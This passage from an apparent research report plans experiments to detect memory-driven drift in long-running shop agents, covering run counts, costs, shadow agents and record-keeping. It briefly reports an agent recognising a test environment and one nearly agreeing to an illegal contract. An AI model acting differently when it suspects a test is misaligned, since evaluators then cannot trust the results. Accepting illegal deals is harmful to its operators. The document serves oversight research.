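The difference should appear in the snapshots from weeks six, seven and eight to show that it lasts. A finding of "no detectable change" requires the 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within 10 points of zero, so a statistically insignificant result is not enough. If the interval extends beyond that range and no other row fits, the result is inconclusive.

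It helps to write these rules as a program before the runs begin. Tallam set a threshold for a follow-up pilot two days in advance, but the script that produced the verdict applied a weaker rule than the written one. Both rules happened to give the same verdict.

### How many runs each group needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a simple approximation for comparing two groups:

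runs per group ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs of the same type, and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. With this formula, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

Suppose the share of discounts granted varies between identical runs with a standard deviation, s, of 10 percentage points. To detect a difference, d, of 10 points, the researchers need 16 × 1² = 16 runs per group. If they only want to detect a difference of 20 points, or 2s, they need 16 × (1/2)² = 4 runs per group.

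The approximation is too optimistic for very small groups. Where it gives 16 runs per group, the real chance of detection is 78%, and 17 runs bring it just above 80%. Where it gives four, the real chance is only about 65%. Five runs raise it to 79% and six to 88%, so six is a safer choice. With four runs per group, a permutation test would also give a significant result only if the groups didn't overlap at all.

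Requiring a change in two kinds of choice makes drift harder to detect. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change and the two are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time. Raising each test's chance to 90% increases this to 81%. For a 90% chance, Lehr replaces the 16 in the formula with 21, which means 21 runs per group when d equals s.

More trials per run can't make up for too few runs. If a copy grants 20% of requests, 200 trials measure that rate with a standard error of about 3 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 3²), or 10.4 points. Even an unlimited number of trials would reduce it only to 10.

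The researchers won't know s until they have run the shop several times. *When Does Memory Help?* reports a pilot followed by a larger preregistered study. But a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of s. If eight pilot runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true value could plausibly be between 7 and 20. At 20, detecting a 10-point difference would take 64 runs per group instead of 16.

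The results from Alisch and colleagues are also a reason not to use too few runs. Across their ten runs, 23 pairs of agents formed a lasting connection in at least four, compared with about 12 expected by chance. When they analyzed random sets of five runs, they could not reliably detect that the same pairs kept connecting.

### What it would cost

Binksmith put the AI Village's computing and infrastructure costs at about $10,000 a month in June 2026, when more than 15 agents were working 20 hours a week. With 15 agents, that comes to about 1,300 agent-hours a month, or $7.70 per agent-hour. At that rate, one eight-week run of the shop would cost about $1,230.

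The estimates below assume that the reset group branches from the growing group, so that each of its runs costs half as much.

| Design | Runs per group | Agent-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, d = 2s | 6 | 2,400 | $18,000 |
| Shop, d = s | 17 | 6,800 | $52,000 |
| Village of ten agents, d = 2s | 6 | 24,000 | $185,000 |
| Village of ten agents, d = s | 17 | 68,000 | $520,000 |

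A village run with ten agents counts as one observation, so a village design needs ten times as many agents as a single-agent design to produce the same number of observations.

The simulated customers and the probes would cost extra. At 180 actions an hour, the Village's costs come to about 4.3 cents an action. Giving six probes 200 times each to every weekly snapshot from all three groups of 17 runs would take about 408,000 short tests. The tests would cost roughly $17,500 if each took one action. These figures are rough because the Village used several models whose costs vary widely.

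### Shadow agents in a real shop

Researchers can run shadow agents alongside the live agent in a real shop, even though they can't restart the shop or give three agents the same customers. A shadow is a copy that receives the same messages and records as the live agent. The software logs the actions the shadow chooses but doesn't carry them out.

Hospitals have tested AI in a similar way. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting kidney obstruction in infants, which ran on new patients with its predictions hidden from doctors. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

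The terminology is less settled than the method. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* calls a run "staged" if it only previews its actions, and uses "shadow" only for a run that writes to a safe test system. A preview is enough for the shop.

The shop would need two shadows. One keeps a frozen copy of the live agent's starting memory. The other receives a new copy of the live agent's current memory each morning, and comparing it with the live agent shows how often two agents with the same memory disagree by chance. Suppose customers open 400 conversations in week eight by asking for a discount. The live agent grants 120 of these requests, the shadow with the same memory would have granted 116, and the frozen shadow would have granted 60. Changes to the live agent's memory since the start therefore account for about 15 percentage points of the 30% of requests it grants.

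The comparison works best for the opening request in each conversation. *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a shadow run shows a model's first response to a real input but not what would have happened next. The customer replies only to the live agent. A shadow that reads the live agent's replies may also start to imitate them, as models did when they took over another agent's transcript in Menon and colleagues' trading experiment.

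For longer conversations, researchers could build a digital copy of the shop as it stood on one date and run different versions of the agent in it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes this approach for physical field studies and warns that running such a copy does not prove cause by itself. Researchers would still need repeated runs and a control group.

Shadows still follow only one shop's history, so an operator with several sites should also make each change at a different time at each site. Suppose an operator of six office shops resets the memory of one shop's agent each week, in random order. If discounts fall most sharply at each shop in the week of its own reset, a seasonal change can't explain the pattern. There are 720 possible orders, so if resets made no difference, the chance of such a match would be at most 1 in 720.

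### What Springdrift's records can and can't show

Staggered changes are useful only if the operator logs every edit to the prompt, tools, model and memory. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system built for this kind of record-keeping. The system ran one agent for one operator over 23 days, 19 of them working days.

Springdrift adds new memory records without overwriting old ones, and logs every model call, tool use and safety decision. By default, it saves the agent's complete state every five minutes in Git, a system for tracking changes to files. The operator can restore any saved state or list everything that changed between two dates. From the logs alone, Brady reconstructed a 56-second episode with six model calls and five tool calls. The memory and log files for the whole deployment took up only 41 megabytes.

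Even with such complete records, an agent restored to an old state may not match the original. Springdrift halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days, calculating the decline when the agent reads the fact. An agent restored from a month-old snapshot would therefore have less confidence in its stored facts than the original had when the snapshot was taken, unless the researcher also set the clock back.

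The deployment itself can't show whether the agent's values drifted. Brady used seven models during the run, tested several providers and adjusted the safety thresholds, so a change in the agent's behavior could have come from any of these or from its memory. Brady also built a detector for drift in the agent's character but did not evaluate it. Replaying the agent's saved memories on a single model could separate the effect of memory from the effects of the other changes, but testing whether another agent would have developed the same way would require more instances.

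### Would a controlled shop be too artificial?

A simulated shop is useful for testing a change that someone has already noticed in a real deployment. It is a poor way to discover unforeseen failures, such as Claudius nearly agreeing to an illegal onion contract. Researchers could make the simulation more realistic by basing its customers on real chats, including attempts to trick the agent, and could use shadows to check the results with real customers.

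An agent might also recognize the shop as a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with Vending-Bench 2. Only agents with growing memories could carry that suspicion from week to week, so comparing them with the frozen group would not reveal the problem. Researchers could search the agents' notes for remarks about being tested, delete those remarks from copies of the notes, and repeat the probes with the edited copies.

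Finding no drift would also not rule out drift in longer deployments. The 29,000 actions in one run are 8% of the number Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken in the Village by November 2026, so the run could miss a change that takes a year to develop.

### When the frozen agent's world becomes different

An agent with a frozen memory and its twin, whose memory grows, soon face different conditions in their shops. If the twin gives discounts to regular customers and they tell their friends, its customers may bargain much harder by week four than the frozen agent's do. Other agents can react even faster than customers. In one test by Alisch and colleagues, an agent sent 574 messages to its regular partner in an unaltered 24-hour run, but none in the run where the researchers had replaced the partner's memory and conversation history.

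The probes avoid this problem because every copy gets the same request. The running agents' situations diverge, but that doesn't invalidate the experiment. *Bias Cascade* (2026) requires experimental groups to differ only in the factor the researchers chose to change, but allows later differences that result from it.

Still, the researchers need to know how much of the difference comes directly from the agent's memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish this direct effect from the total effect, which also includes what the agent's past actions did to its surroundings. The reset group lets the researchers estimate both. Suppose that in the first days after the reset, growing agents grant 50% of discount requests, reset agents grant 35% and frozen agents grant 20%.

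growing − frozen = (growing − reset) + (reset − frozen)

30 points = 15 points + 15 points

The growing and reset agents serve copies of the same customers, so the 15-point difference between them comes from memory. The reset and frozen agents have the same memory, so the other 15 points come from customers who learned to bargain. Without a reset group, researchers might have attributed all 30 points to a change in the agent.

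This calculation works only for the first few days, because reset agents start building new memories immediately. Regular customers may also push harder when an agent forgets what it promised them. Counting only requests from people who had never bought anything from the agent would reduce that problem.
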